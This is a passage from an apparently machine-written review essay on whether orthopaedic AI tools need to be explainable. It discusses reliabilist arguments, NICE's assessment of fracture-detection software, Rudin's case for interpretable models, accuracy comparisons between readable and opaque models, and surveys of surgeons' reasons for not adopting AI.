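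They list four signs of reliability. Developers can check a program against known solutions and real measurements, and can test whether its results are artefacts of the way they built it. The program's methods may have a record of success or failure, and experts can judge its results. For a fracture tool, this could mean comparing its answers with CT scans and running it on slightly darker copies of the same films. A surgeon can learn the results of such tests without knowing how the network works internally.

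Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem. When a second program produces a heatmap to explain a network, the surgeon needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against accepting a heatmap just because it looks right, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Researchers can also test an explanation method, for instance by blanking out the highlighted area and checking whether the score falls. Anyone who trusts a network because it passed its tests should be willing to trust an explanation method that passed its own. Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency. They say their account doesn't require it, but later propose it as a further sign of reliability and call it necessary.

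Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable output justifies belief but does not by itself justify action. In their example, a model detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first. Similarly, a surgeon who fully believes that a patient has a 7% risk of complications must still find out whether the patient would accept that risk for a less painful knee. To have this conversation, Durán and Jongsma say, the physician must be able to explain what the treatment options involve, not how the algorithm works. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque models.

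### Doubts about current explanations

Other critics would welcome good explanations but think current methods don't provide them. The best-known are Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes their argument that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single output. In their view, a clinician often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and falls back on intuition. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems and monitor them for flaws and biases.

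Boris Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in 2021. They use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that a post hoc explanation has made an opaque model clearer, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Two 2026 reviews in other specialties suggest that the problem persists. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes post hoc explanations as unstable, inconsistent and of limited fidelity to the model. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study that had comprehensively tested its explanations with clinicians.

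Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can be unreliable, but they think the objection about single outputs applies mainly to some kinds of data, such as images. Each input in a patient's records already has a meaning, unlike a highlighted patch of pixels, so a clinician who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible. They also think every tool should be thoroughly tested, and that whether it needs an explanation as well depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, while a tool that predicts complications may. Explanations could also make trials more efficient by helping developers discard implausible models before testing them on patients.

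### Whether an opaque model is like a drug

The comparison with lithium supports the reliabilist claim that a good trial can justify using something nobody understands, but it is less helpful to a surgeon looking at one output. A psychiatrist deciding whether to prescribe lithium can rely on its average effect in similar patients. A fracture tool gives a separate answer for each film, and its average accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong.

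Blackman and Veerapen quote two further objections. The first is that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of its images ungradable. The second objection is that doctors know which factors they weigh when they prescribe lithium, and can decide against it if a patient differs too much from the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can make the same check for an opaque model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This works for age or sex, but a surgeon may not know which other differences affect the model's output.

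Cinà and colleagues call the comparison with drugs misguided. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users of complex devices need some knowledge of how those devices work and fail.

Diagnostic tests are a closer comparison than drugs. Doctors act on blood tests that are sometimes wrong, and they allow for the known error rates without being able to identify the false results. An AI tool can improve on this if it gives calibrated probabilities. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 films and estimates how likely each of its answers is to be correct:

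| Stated chance of being correct | Films | Expected errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| All films | 1,000 | 76 |

The tool is right 92.4% of the time, but more than half of its errors are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. A surgeon who takes a second look at those films, or orders a scan, could catch many of the errors without any explanation from the tool.

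Subgroup results help in a similar way. If a tool finds 95% of wrist fractures in healthy adults but only 75% in people with osteoporosis, a surgeon should be less reassured by a negative result in the second group.

This is a good reply to the objection about single outputs, but it has limits. Calibration describes groups, so it cannot identify which of the 100 doubtful answers are wrong. Probabilities that are accurate in one hospital may be inaccurate in another with different patients or scanners. Subgroups are often too small for precise estimates. If a tool finds 18 of 20 fractures in children with a rare bone disease, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The reply also depends on these analyses having been done, and *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026) found that calibration was reported inconsistently for models predicting outcomes of joint replacement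 and spine surgery.

### What adequate proof would be

External validation is the minimum evidence of performance. Developers should finalise the model before testing it, preferably on every eligible patient over a set period. If researchers select only clear fractures and clearly normal films, they leave out the cases in which clinicians most need help. They should also count the films that the software could not process, because a tool that rejects difficult images may look more accurate than it is.

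Even an accurate tool may not help patients. Clinicians may ignore its correct warnings or accept its false ones, and the extra fractures it detects might have healed without treatment. Researchers therefore need to study clinicians using the tool, preferably in prospective studies, which enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. A randomised trial is the most convincing design because chance decides who receives AI-supported care.

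*Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), suggests two studies of how well these tools perform. In one, clinicians would read films with and without AI, and researchers would compare both sets of readings with a reference diagnosis, ideally from an expert panel that had not seen the AI's answers. The other would compare patients' outcomes before and after a hospital introduced the tool. It would count recalls to hospital, injuries that worsened before a radiologist's report arrived, and unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics. Outcomes can change over time for other reasons, so the plan recommends also collecting data at a hospital without the tool.

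Testing has to continue after release. NICE wants companies to report which version they tested and how they will monitor the effect of updates. It also wants researchers to measure the accuracy of the software alone and of clinicians using it. If the software stays accurate but the clinicians using it become less accurate, they may have begun to accept its mistakes.

### How far orthopaedic AI has got

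Orthopaedic AI has many accuracy studies but little evidence of benefit to patients. Yapıcı reviewed 73 papers and classed 48 (66%) as level III evidence, mostly tests on retrospective data, and only 11 as level I or II. These levels describe a study's design and do not show whether a model is sound. Yapıcı found few prospective studies of the effect on care and limited external validation, which was also rare in the reviews of implant sizing and blood clots described earlier. Yapıcı also notes that one network appeared to predict hip fractures partly from information about the patient and the hospital.

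*Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics* examined 21 existing reviews and found imaging the most mature field, with some tools in early clinical use. Planning, risk prediction and decision support were less developed. Robotics and navigation improved technical precision during operations, but few studies showed better long-term results for patients. Its authors argue that the main challenge has moved from building algorithms to getting them into care, and they propose that a tool must show, in order, clinical validity, fit with workflow and benefit to patients before it enters routine use.

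The evidence is stronger in breast screening, where a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial supports using AI in screening even if no one can explain its individual scores, but it doesn't show whether good explanations would have improved the results.

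### What NICE decided about fracture tools

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025) is an early value assessment, which lets patients use a promising technology before the evidence is complete. It allowed urgent care services to use BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert for two years while the companies collect more evidence. It restricted a fifth tool, qMSK, to research because NICE found no study comparing clinicians with and without the tool.

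The committee considered 16 studies. In the main ones, clinicians found more fractures with AI, and none showed a loss of specificity.

| Tool | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

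These gains may be overstated. Clinical experts told the committee that unaided clinicians did worse in the studies than they would in practice, which left more room for AI to improve their results. Most studies were retrospective, and readers usually saw the films without seeing the patient or the case notes. No study took place in urgent care in the United Kingdom. Some studies used the AI's result as part of the reference diagnosis, which makes the software look more accurate.

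NICE's assessment of Rayvolve shows why it matters which version of a tool is tested. The economic model used a study in which the tool's specificity was 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided clinicians, and estimated that Rayvolve would do more harm than good once costs were included. The manufacturer replied that the study had tested an outdated version. After considering a more favourable study, the committee accepted that Rayvolve could be cost-effective.

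Before it recommends routine use, NICE will require evidence of how accurate the tools are in NHS urgent care and how they affect patients and services. It also wants results by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, type of fracture and bone disease. Its evidence plan lists no subgroup evidence for any of the four tools, although the guidance discusses two studies in children. Surgeons therefore still lack many of the subgroup results that would help them judge a single output.

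NICE does not include explainability in its conditions or its list of missing evidence. The committee did want hospitals to tell patients that AI is being used and to give staff clear instructions for when they disagree with it. To limit over-reliance, it suggested that clinicians read each film before looking at the AI result. Under the plan, researchers should also record the likely reasons for disagreements, but they could do this by reviewing the films, without any explanation from the model.

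The recommendations have not changed since. NICE (2025) has renumbered the guidance and will review it if new evidence is likely to alter its advice. The two-year period is due to end in January 2027. Later in 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection of vertebral fragility fractures* (2025) took the same approach to five tools that look for fractures in weakened spines.

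NICE's decision shows that a health service can adopt opaque tools without asking for explanations, but that decision depends on how clinicians use the tools. The committee judged the clinical risk low because a clinician makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or reporting radiographer usually reviews the X-ray later. That review can catch a missed wrist fracture within days or weeks, but an error in a hip replacement plan may not be discovered until the implant is in place.

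## The view that risk models should be readable by design

Supporters of explanation want opaque models to come with reasons, and reliabilists want evidence that the models work. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should seldom use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should instead build models people can read without a second method to explain them.

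Rudin's main argument against post hoc explanation is that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the user can't tell which ones. Even when it matches the model's prediction, it can rely on different variables. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate it, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

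This argument is weaker against SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the prediction. SHAP summarises a model rather than imitating it, so it can leave things out without being false. But a surgeon still can't use one patient's SHAP values to work out what the model would predict for the next patient.

Rudin also objects that complicated models are prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three-quarters of all forms will contain at least one mistake. A three-rule model that used only age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

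In orthopaedics, Oettl and colleagues recommend explainable boosting machines, a type of readable model, because clinicians can trace how they reach a prediction. However, they present them alongside heatmaps and SHAP, not as a replacement for opaque models. The 2026 guide by Longo and colleagues, which Oettl co-wrote, lists heatmaps, SHAP and LIME as the common methods and omits explainable boosting machines. Neither paper adopts Rudin's stricter position.

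### How an additive model works

An explainable boosting machine starts from a baseline, adds a contribution for each feature, and then adds contributions for a few selected pairs of features. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $x_i$ is the patient's value for feature $i$. Each $f_i$ depends on a single feature, so developers can plot it as a curve. They can show each pairwise term $f_{ij}$ as a coloured grid, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains. Logistic regression, in its usual form, is the special case with only straight lines and no pairwise terms.

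Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first software for these models in *InterpretML*. The program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining error using one feature, then does the same with the next, cycling through the features many times. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees for age add up to one age curve. In a random forest, each tree mixes many features, so the model can't be reduced to one curve per feature.

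Suppose an invented model predicts the risk of infection after knee replacement. A surgeon enters the details of a 68-year-old smoker with a body mass index (BMI) of 41. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is 9.4%, which means that her diabetes is poorly controlled. The model adds up these contributions:

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Effect on the odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | −4.6 | 0.010 |
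| BMI of 41 | +0.7 | × 2.0 |
| Smoker | +0.4 | × 1.5 |
| Age of 68 | −0.1 | × 0.9 |
| HbA1c of 9.4% | −0.3 | × 0.7 |
| BMI and HbA1c together | +0.1 | × 1.1 |
| Total | −3.8 | 0.022 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 2.2%. The surgeon can see that the model doubles the odds for obesity but lowers them for poorly controlled diabetes, which makes no medical sense. The plotted curve shows the contribution of HbA1c rising to +0.6 at 8.5% and then dropping to −0.3 above 9%. Perhaps the hospital operates on patients above 9% only after a diabetes team has treated them. At a hospital without such a team, the low estimate would be falsely reassuring. If the developers hold the curve at +0.6 from 8.5% upwards, this patient's total becomes −2.9 and her risk 5.2%.

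SHAP values might have revealed the same dip in an opaque model, but nobody could have corrected that model by editing a single curve.

Dips like this appear in real hospital records. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to records of patients with pneumonia. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, were more likely to survive than the trend at lower levels would suggest. In recent intensive care records, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine and fell sharply at severe levels, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often. The researchers argue that any accurate model trained on such records will learn these patterns. If the model is opaque, its users will not be able to see them.

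The dip describes the records correctly, so editing it out of the curve will make the model predict less well for patients who receive the same care. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), an engineering study in which experts can prune the same type of model, acknowledges that the result may be less accurate. Experts can also be wrong, and if they flatten every surprising curve, they will learn nothing new from the data.

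### The cost in accuracy

Critics object that readable models predict less well, and Oettl and colleagues concede that explainability can come at the expense of accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful variables. Because every dataset is limited, many models fit it almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely at least one of them is readable. This gives developers a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Having many such models also means that two equally accurate readable ones may attribute the same patient's risk to different factors.

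Nori and colleagues report that explainable boosting machines can be as accurate as many opaque models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes them as comparable to XGBoost, a popular program that builds hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia work described earlier, co-wrote both *InterpretML* and the study by Lengerich and colleagues. Much of the favourable evidence therefore comes from people who developed the method, so tests by other researchers on orthopaedic data are more informative.

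The largest study comes from Sweden. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues (2026) used only national registers to predict hip fractures in 3,542,647 people aged 50 or over who had not recently taken osteoporosis drugs. Over a median follow-up of nine years, 142,327 of them broke a hip. The researchers started with 139,980 variables on diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and social circumstances, and tested the finished models on 10% of the population, which they had set aside.

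Their main model was DeepSurv, a neural network that predicts the time until an event. Its AUC for fractures within one year was 0.89 with 2,500 variables and 0.88 with only 35. XGBoost also reached 0.89 with 2,500 variables. Cox regression, the standard statistical method for such data, reached 0.87. In its usual form, Cox regression multiplies a person's risk by a fixed ratio for each factor, so a 35-variable version fits on one page. Cutting DeepSurv to 35 variables doesn't make it readable, because it is still a neural network.

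A model with an AUC of 0.89 ranks two more pairs of people correctly out of every hundred than a model with an AUC of 0.87. The network and the Cox models both overestimated risk at first, but after the researchers corrected this, their probabilities closely matched the observed fracture rates.

The full network identified 84% of the people who broke a hip within two years, whereas looking only for people with a recent fracture, as Swedish prevention services do, identified 12%. The network also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 79% compared with 98%. The choice of threshold affects far more people than the choice of model. If the 35-variable network were set to catch 80% of fractures among 739,352 women aged 65 to 79, it would flag 344,201 of them, and only 4,513 of those would break a hip within two years.

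The study supports Rudin's position on accuracy, with some caveats. People who broke a hip were on average 12 years older than those who did not, so age alone separates the groups fairly well and leaves less for a complex model to add. The researchers also used XGBoost to help choose the variables, so the simple models benefited from an opaque one, though Rudin accepts this use. The Swedish researchers have not yet tested their models in another country or in practice.

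Issa, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, compared logistic regression with models that combine many decision trees for predicting death after hip fracture surgery. They used full and short lists of variables, and tested models built on American records from 2011 to 2017 using 47,276 operations from 2018 to 2020. The review *Transparency of reporting and methodological conduct* includes a study that compared XGBoost with a form of logistic regression for predicting dislocation within 90 days of shoulder replacement.

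| Outcome | Source | Readable model, AUC | Opaque model, AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hip fracture within a year | Axelsson and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Death within 30 days, full preoperative data | Issa and colleagues | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| The same, 10 preoperative variables | Issa and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.751 |
| The same, full data including the operation and recovery | Issa and colleagues | 0.829 | 0.865 |
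| The same, 11 variables including the operation and recovery | Issa and colleagues | 0.817 | 0.838 |
| Shoulder dislocation within 90 days | *Transparency of reporting and methodological conduct* | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Readable models performed slightly worse than opaque ones before surgery, and the gap was larger once the models had information about the operation and recovery. For their public online calculator, Issa and colleagues chose an opaque 15-variable model with an AUC of 0.77 over a 10-variable logistic model with an AUC of 0.75. Rudin would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A regulator applying that rule would have to decide whether a difference of 0.02 counts as equal. Her milder proposal would require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

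Other comparisons show small differences. In *Leveraging machine learning for duration of surgery prediction*, XGBoost's estimates of operating time for hip replacement were off by an average of 12.6 minutes, and linear regression's by 13.3 minutes. *Predicting Functional Outcomes of Total Hip Arthroplasty Using Machine Learning*, a review of seven studies, concludes that machine learning may have a "marginal advantage" over regression. *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium* found that logistic regression with eight variables ranked patients by delirium risk about as well as models using all the data, and was better calibrated than XGBoost.

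Sharma and colleagues report a much wider gap in their review of orthopaedic complications. AUCs were typically 0.75 to 0.90 for machine learning and 0.60 to 0.75 for regression. In spine fusion, deep networks predicted implant failure and failed bone union with AUCs more than 0.10 higher than Cox regression. However, the ranges combine different outcomes and hospitals, and many studies tested their models only on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Such tests favour flexible models, which can learn a hospital's peculiarities. Sharma and colleagues also warn against comparing AUCs across studies.

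Comparisons with plain regression may also exaggerate how much accuracy readable models lose, because regression misses curved relationships unless the analyst adds them. An explainable boosting machine is a better readable alternative because it learns them automatically. Heiting, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty*, used one on 227,959 knee replacements in Pennsylvania. It had an AUC of 0.74 for death within 90 days, 0.62 for readmission within 90 days and 0.64 for repeat surgery within a year. Allowing up to five pairwise terms made little difference. However, they did not test an opaque model on the same patients, and Caruana is again a co-author.

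### Decision trees and the POTTER calculator

Some readable models are decision trees, which reach an estimate through a series of questions instead of adding up contributions. A surgeon can read the answers as the reason for the estimate. The best-known surgical example is POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk), a phone app for patients who need emergency surgery. Its developers trained the trees on the records of nearly 400,000 patients. As *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* describes, each answer determines the next question, so a laboratory result can matter for one patient and not be needed for another. According to *Validation of the emergency surgery score (ESS) in a UK patient population*, the app needs between 4 and 11 answers to predict death.

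POTTER had an AUC of 0.92 for predicting death in emergency general surgery when its developers tested it. Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues later tested it on 194 patients at a Brazilian hospital (*The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, 2023). They included 25 patients with injuries, although the developers had not designed POTTER for trauma. The AUC was 0.89 for death and 0.86 for complications. Only 20 patients died, so the true AUC for death could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.98.

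Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, doubt that POTTER is as readable as it seems. They describe trees with hundreds of decision points, some dozens of levels deep, and note that random forests still predict better. A surgeon may easily follow one patient's path through such a tree but can't take in all of it, so is unlikely to notice an implausible branch that affects other patients.

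Twick and colleagues also criticise the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which many surgeons use. Its model is a logistic regression with 21 inputs, which is readable in principle, but surgeons can't see how it reaches a result because the software displays only the patient's risk and not what each input contributes.

### Images and very long models

Rudin's argument works best for tables in which each column already means something, whereas the individual pixels of an X-ray have no fixed meaning. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 50,176 brightness values, and a curve for each would be useless because the same pixel may show bone in one patient and background in another. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in image recognition and that readability is harder to define for images.

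Developers can measure features of an image and feed them into a readable model. A surgeon can check features such as joint-space width or the angle of a fracture. In radiomics, software calculates hundreds of statistics about brightness and texture within an outlined area. Longo and colleagues call these features interpretable and recommend radiomics for small datasets, but they prefer deep learning when there is plenty of data and accuracy matters most. A surgeon would struggle to interpret many of the texture statistics, even if an engineer could audit each formula. Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but a network still calculates the similarity.

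Even tables can be too long to read easily. *DNAMite* (2024), which develops additive models for predicting when an event will happen, counts a model as readable if simple plots describe it completely. A model with 400 curves would meet that definition, although no surgeon would study them all. Pairwise terms can add many more plots, since 20 features form 190 possible pairs. Rudin favours models with few terms, citing research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

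Restricting a model to a short list of inputs may barely reduce its accuracy. Twick and colleagues trained models on 4,004 operations to predict surgical site infection. A model that used features selected from 741 preoperative candidates had an AUC of 0.759, and one limited to risk factors from earlier research had an AUC of 0.762. The difference is too small to mean much in a dataset of this size. Both models were opaque combinations of decision trees, but the second used only factors that surgeons would recognise.

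### Predictive weight and cause

A surgeon who sees that a factor raises a patient's predicted risk may conclude that changing it would lower the actual risk. No prediction model can establish this by itself, however readable it is. Twick and colleagues found that patients who received antibiotics in the two hours before surgery had five times the odds of infection. Surgeons give these antibiotics to prevent infection, and probably gave them more often before high-risk operations such as bowel surgery. A model could use the antibiotics to predict infection fairly well, but a surgeon who withheld them to lower the predicted risk would cause infections.

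In the 35-variable Swedish network, the most important factors after age and sex were the number of prescriptions in the past year and marital status. A long list of prescriptions is a sign of poor health, but stopping the drugs would not necessarily strengthen a patient's bones.

Heiting and colleagues draw a conclusion their model doesn't support. Their curves showed a higher risk of repeat surgery before the age of 63.5, and a higher risk of readmission and a longer hospital stay after 73.5. They concluded that the optimal age for a knee replacement lies between the two. But the curves compare different people who had surgery at different ages, so they don't show what would happen if a 61-year-old waited three years. People who need a new knee at 61 may have had a serious injury or lead more active lives. Waiting would not undo an injury, and it would mean three more years of pain. Heiting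 and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes around 65 reflect eligibility for Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

SHAP values have the same limitation because they only divide up the model's prediction among its features. In an additive model without pairwise terms, a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale is the height of its curve compared with the average patient, so it adds no information about causes.

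Suppose the invented patient lost enough weight to reduce her BMI to 34, which lowered BMI's contribution in the model from +0.7 to +0.2. If nothing else changed, the corrected model would lower her predicted risk from 5.2% to 3.2%. But the model learned from people who already had a BMI of 34, not from people who had just dieted to reach it. Rapid weight loss could leave her malnourished, which might make infection more likely. The best way to find out whether losing weight lowers the risk would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to lose weight before surgery or to have surgery without losing weight first. Oettl and colleagues mention causal AI, which aims to separate cause from correlation, as an emerging field. When such methods rely on existing records, their results depend on assumptions about which factors influence which, and a surgeon can't check those assumptions by reading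 the model's curves.

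## Whether opacity is what keeps surgeons from using AI

Several surveys have asked surgeons why they don't use AI, but they are a poor test of whether opacity is the main reason, because most of their published questions and results don't mention it. There is even less evidence on whether explainable tools spread faster than opaque ones.

### Who answered the surveys

Five surveys cover orthopaedics. Familiari, Saithna and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring artificial intelligence in orthopaedics*, report a survey by ISAKOS, an international society for knee surgery, sports medicine and arthroscopy (keyhole joint surgery). Rupp, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Orthopaedic surgeons display a positive outlook towards artificial intelligence*, surveyed members of AGA, a society of joint surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Baciu, Măciuceanu Zărnescu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating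 Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice*, surveyed orthopaedic doctors in Romania. Mass General's *Orthopedic Surgeons Likely to Trust Risk Stratification Models Driven by AI* describes a five-question survey at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Paone (2026), in *AAOS takes orthopedic surgeons’ temperature on a variety of issues*, summarises answers from a panel run by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS).

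Colorectal (bowel) surgeons provide a comparison. Kinross, Lam and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland for *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*.

| Source | Respondents | Response rate | Is explanation mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiari and colleagues | 211, worldwide, early 2023 | Not reported | No |
| Rupp and colleagues | 360 of 4,159 invited, January 2023 | 8.7% | Not among the leading drawbacks |
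| Baciu and colleagues | 166 in Romania, 2026 | Unknown | Not among the reported barriers |
| Mass General | 31 of 90 at one hospital | 34% | No |
| Paone | 524 in the United States, 2026 | Not reported | Not in the published findings |
| Kinross and colleagues | 122 colorectal surgeons, early 2025 | Not reported | Not among the reported barriers |

Kinross and colleagues report that 61% of 200 submitted questionnaires were complete, but this isn't a response rate, and they don't report how many members received a questionnaire. The Romanian researchers sent theirs to doctors they knew and asked them to pass it on, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Members of the American panel volunteer for monthly surveys, and AAOS tells them in *Member Insights Panel* that their feedback helps shape medical devices and drugs.

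### The reasons surgeons give

In the ISAKOS survey, 53 of the 211 respondents (25.1%) used AI in their practice, while 201 (95.3%) were interested in using it in future. The gap between those figures is what the opacity argument tries to explain. The survey also asked for the main reasons not to use AI "at this point in time". Respondents could tick more than one of these answers:

| Reason | Times chosen | Share of all answers | Share of the 211 respondents |
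|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No information available | 80 | 30.2% | 38% |
| High cost for low value | 79 | 29.8% | 37% |
| No evidence of efficacy | 64 | 24.2% | 30% |
| National regulation | 33 | 12.5% | 16% |
| Others | 9 | 3.4% | 4% |

Familiari and colleagues report each reason only as a share of all answers, and at one point describe the 24.2% as a share of participants. The share of surgeons who gave each reason was therefore somewhat higher than the paper suggests.

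The survey did not list opacity among the reasons for not using AI. A surgeon who avoided AI because of it could have ticked "Others", or perhaps "No information available", which might mean no information about how a model works but might equally mean that the surgeon had never heard of a suitable product. People tend to choose from the reasons they are given, so the nine ticks for "Others" don't measure how many surgeons object to opaque models. The survey does show that many had more basic reasons for not using AI, since more than half of the respondents said they did not know where it was used in orthopaedics.

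The Romanian survey is more recent, and its doctors had more experience with AI. About 12% used AI tools frequently, 28% used them occasionally and another 23% had tried them. Each doctor chose one main barrier. Lack of knowledge and training came first (23.5%), followed by lack of trust in the results (19.3%), cost (16.3%), inadequate technology (13.9%) and difficulty fitting AI into the clinical workflow (12%). Opacity was not on the list, but some of the doctors who chose lack of trust may have had it in mind. If all of them did, opacity would be the main barrier for about one doctor in five. Others might also have chosen it if it had been listed.

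Baciu and colleagues also asked which single measure would do most to help orthopaedic doctors adopt AI. The most common answer was strong scientific evidence of effectiveness and safety (21.7%), just ahead of training (19.9%). Clear professional guidelines (14.5%) and better digital infrastructure (12.7%) came next. Better explanations of the output were not among the reported answers. The doctors also worried more about how well AI performs than about how it reaches its results. Incorrect results were the main risk for 28.3%, and errors or biases in the algorithms were the main risk for 24.1%. Explanations might help doctors catch such errors, but better testing might also help.

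When AAOS asked a panel of American orthopaedic surgeons how they judge new technology, 40% said they would consider whether it improved workflow and efficiency. Nearly half said reimbursement or administrative burdens sometimes stopped them from trying new technologies, and another 29% said this happened often or almost always. The questions covered technology in general, including surgical robots, which have no black-box diagnosis to explain. The answers show that American orthopaedic surgeons face large obstacles unrelated to opacity, but they don't show how large an obstacle opacity is by comparison.

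### Distrust and its causes

Survey questions about trust are more relevant to the opacity argument, because its supporters say that surgeons distrust what they cannot check. In the colorectal survey, 72.1% of respondents agreed that distrust among surgeons was a barrier to AI. More agreed that lack of regulatory guidance (86.1%), lack of education about AI (79.5%) and cost (78.7%) were barriers. The survey had only 122 respondents, so the gap between cost and distrust is eight people.

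The 72.1% is a judgement about other surgeons. Most respondents were themselves favourable to AI, and 76.2% thought it would improve patients' outcomes. We also cannot tell from the 72.1% figure why surgeons might distrust AI. They could doubt its accuracy, fear being sued or dislike the companies that sell it, and only 38.5% of respondents considered industry a trustworthy partner. Kinross and colleagues include "Appropriate Transparency and Explainability" among the good practices the specialty should adopt, but to build trust they recommend continuous monitoring and regular audits of the tools' performance.

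The surveys behind the 72.1% and the 19.3% in Romania also asked different kinds of question. The colorectal surgeons could agree with every barrier on the list, while the Romanian doctors had to pick one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Cost shows the same pattern, at 78.7% among the colorectal surgeons and 16.3% among the Romanian doctors.

Baciu and colleagues modelled how trust relates to doctors' intention to use AI. They asked several questions about each of five factors, then estimated how strongly each factor was associated with a favourable attitude to AI, holding the other four constant. The standardised coefficients were 0.27 for perceived usefulness, 0.22 for digital skills, 0.21 for advantages over existing methods, and 0.18 each for ease of use and trust. A doctor whose trust was one standard deviation above average would therefore have an attitude 0.18 standard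 deviations more favourable. Attitude in turn had a coefficient of 0.65 for intention to use AI. Multiplying each factor's coefficient by 0.65 gives its association with intention through attitude, which is about 0.12 for trust and 0.18 for usefulness.

Trust matters in this model, but slightly less than whether doctors think AI would help them. The trust questions covered whether the results were reliable and whether doctors would take AI's advice into account. As the paper describes them, none covered whether doctors understood how a tool reached its answer. The model therefore does not test the claim in the paper's introduction that surgeons need to understand the logic behind AI recommendations.

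The AGA survey provides indirect evidence for the opacity argument. Rupp and colleagues asked surgeons which of four hypothetical uses of AI they would be open to. Of the respondents, 75.7% were open to AI analysing an X-ray or scan, with a specialist then reviewing both the image and the AI's findings. Only 41.3% were open to AI analysing a patient's preoperative data and suggesting a treatment, with a specialist making the decision.

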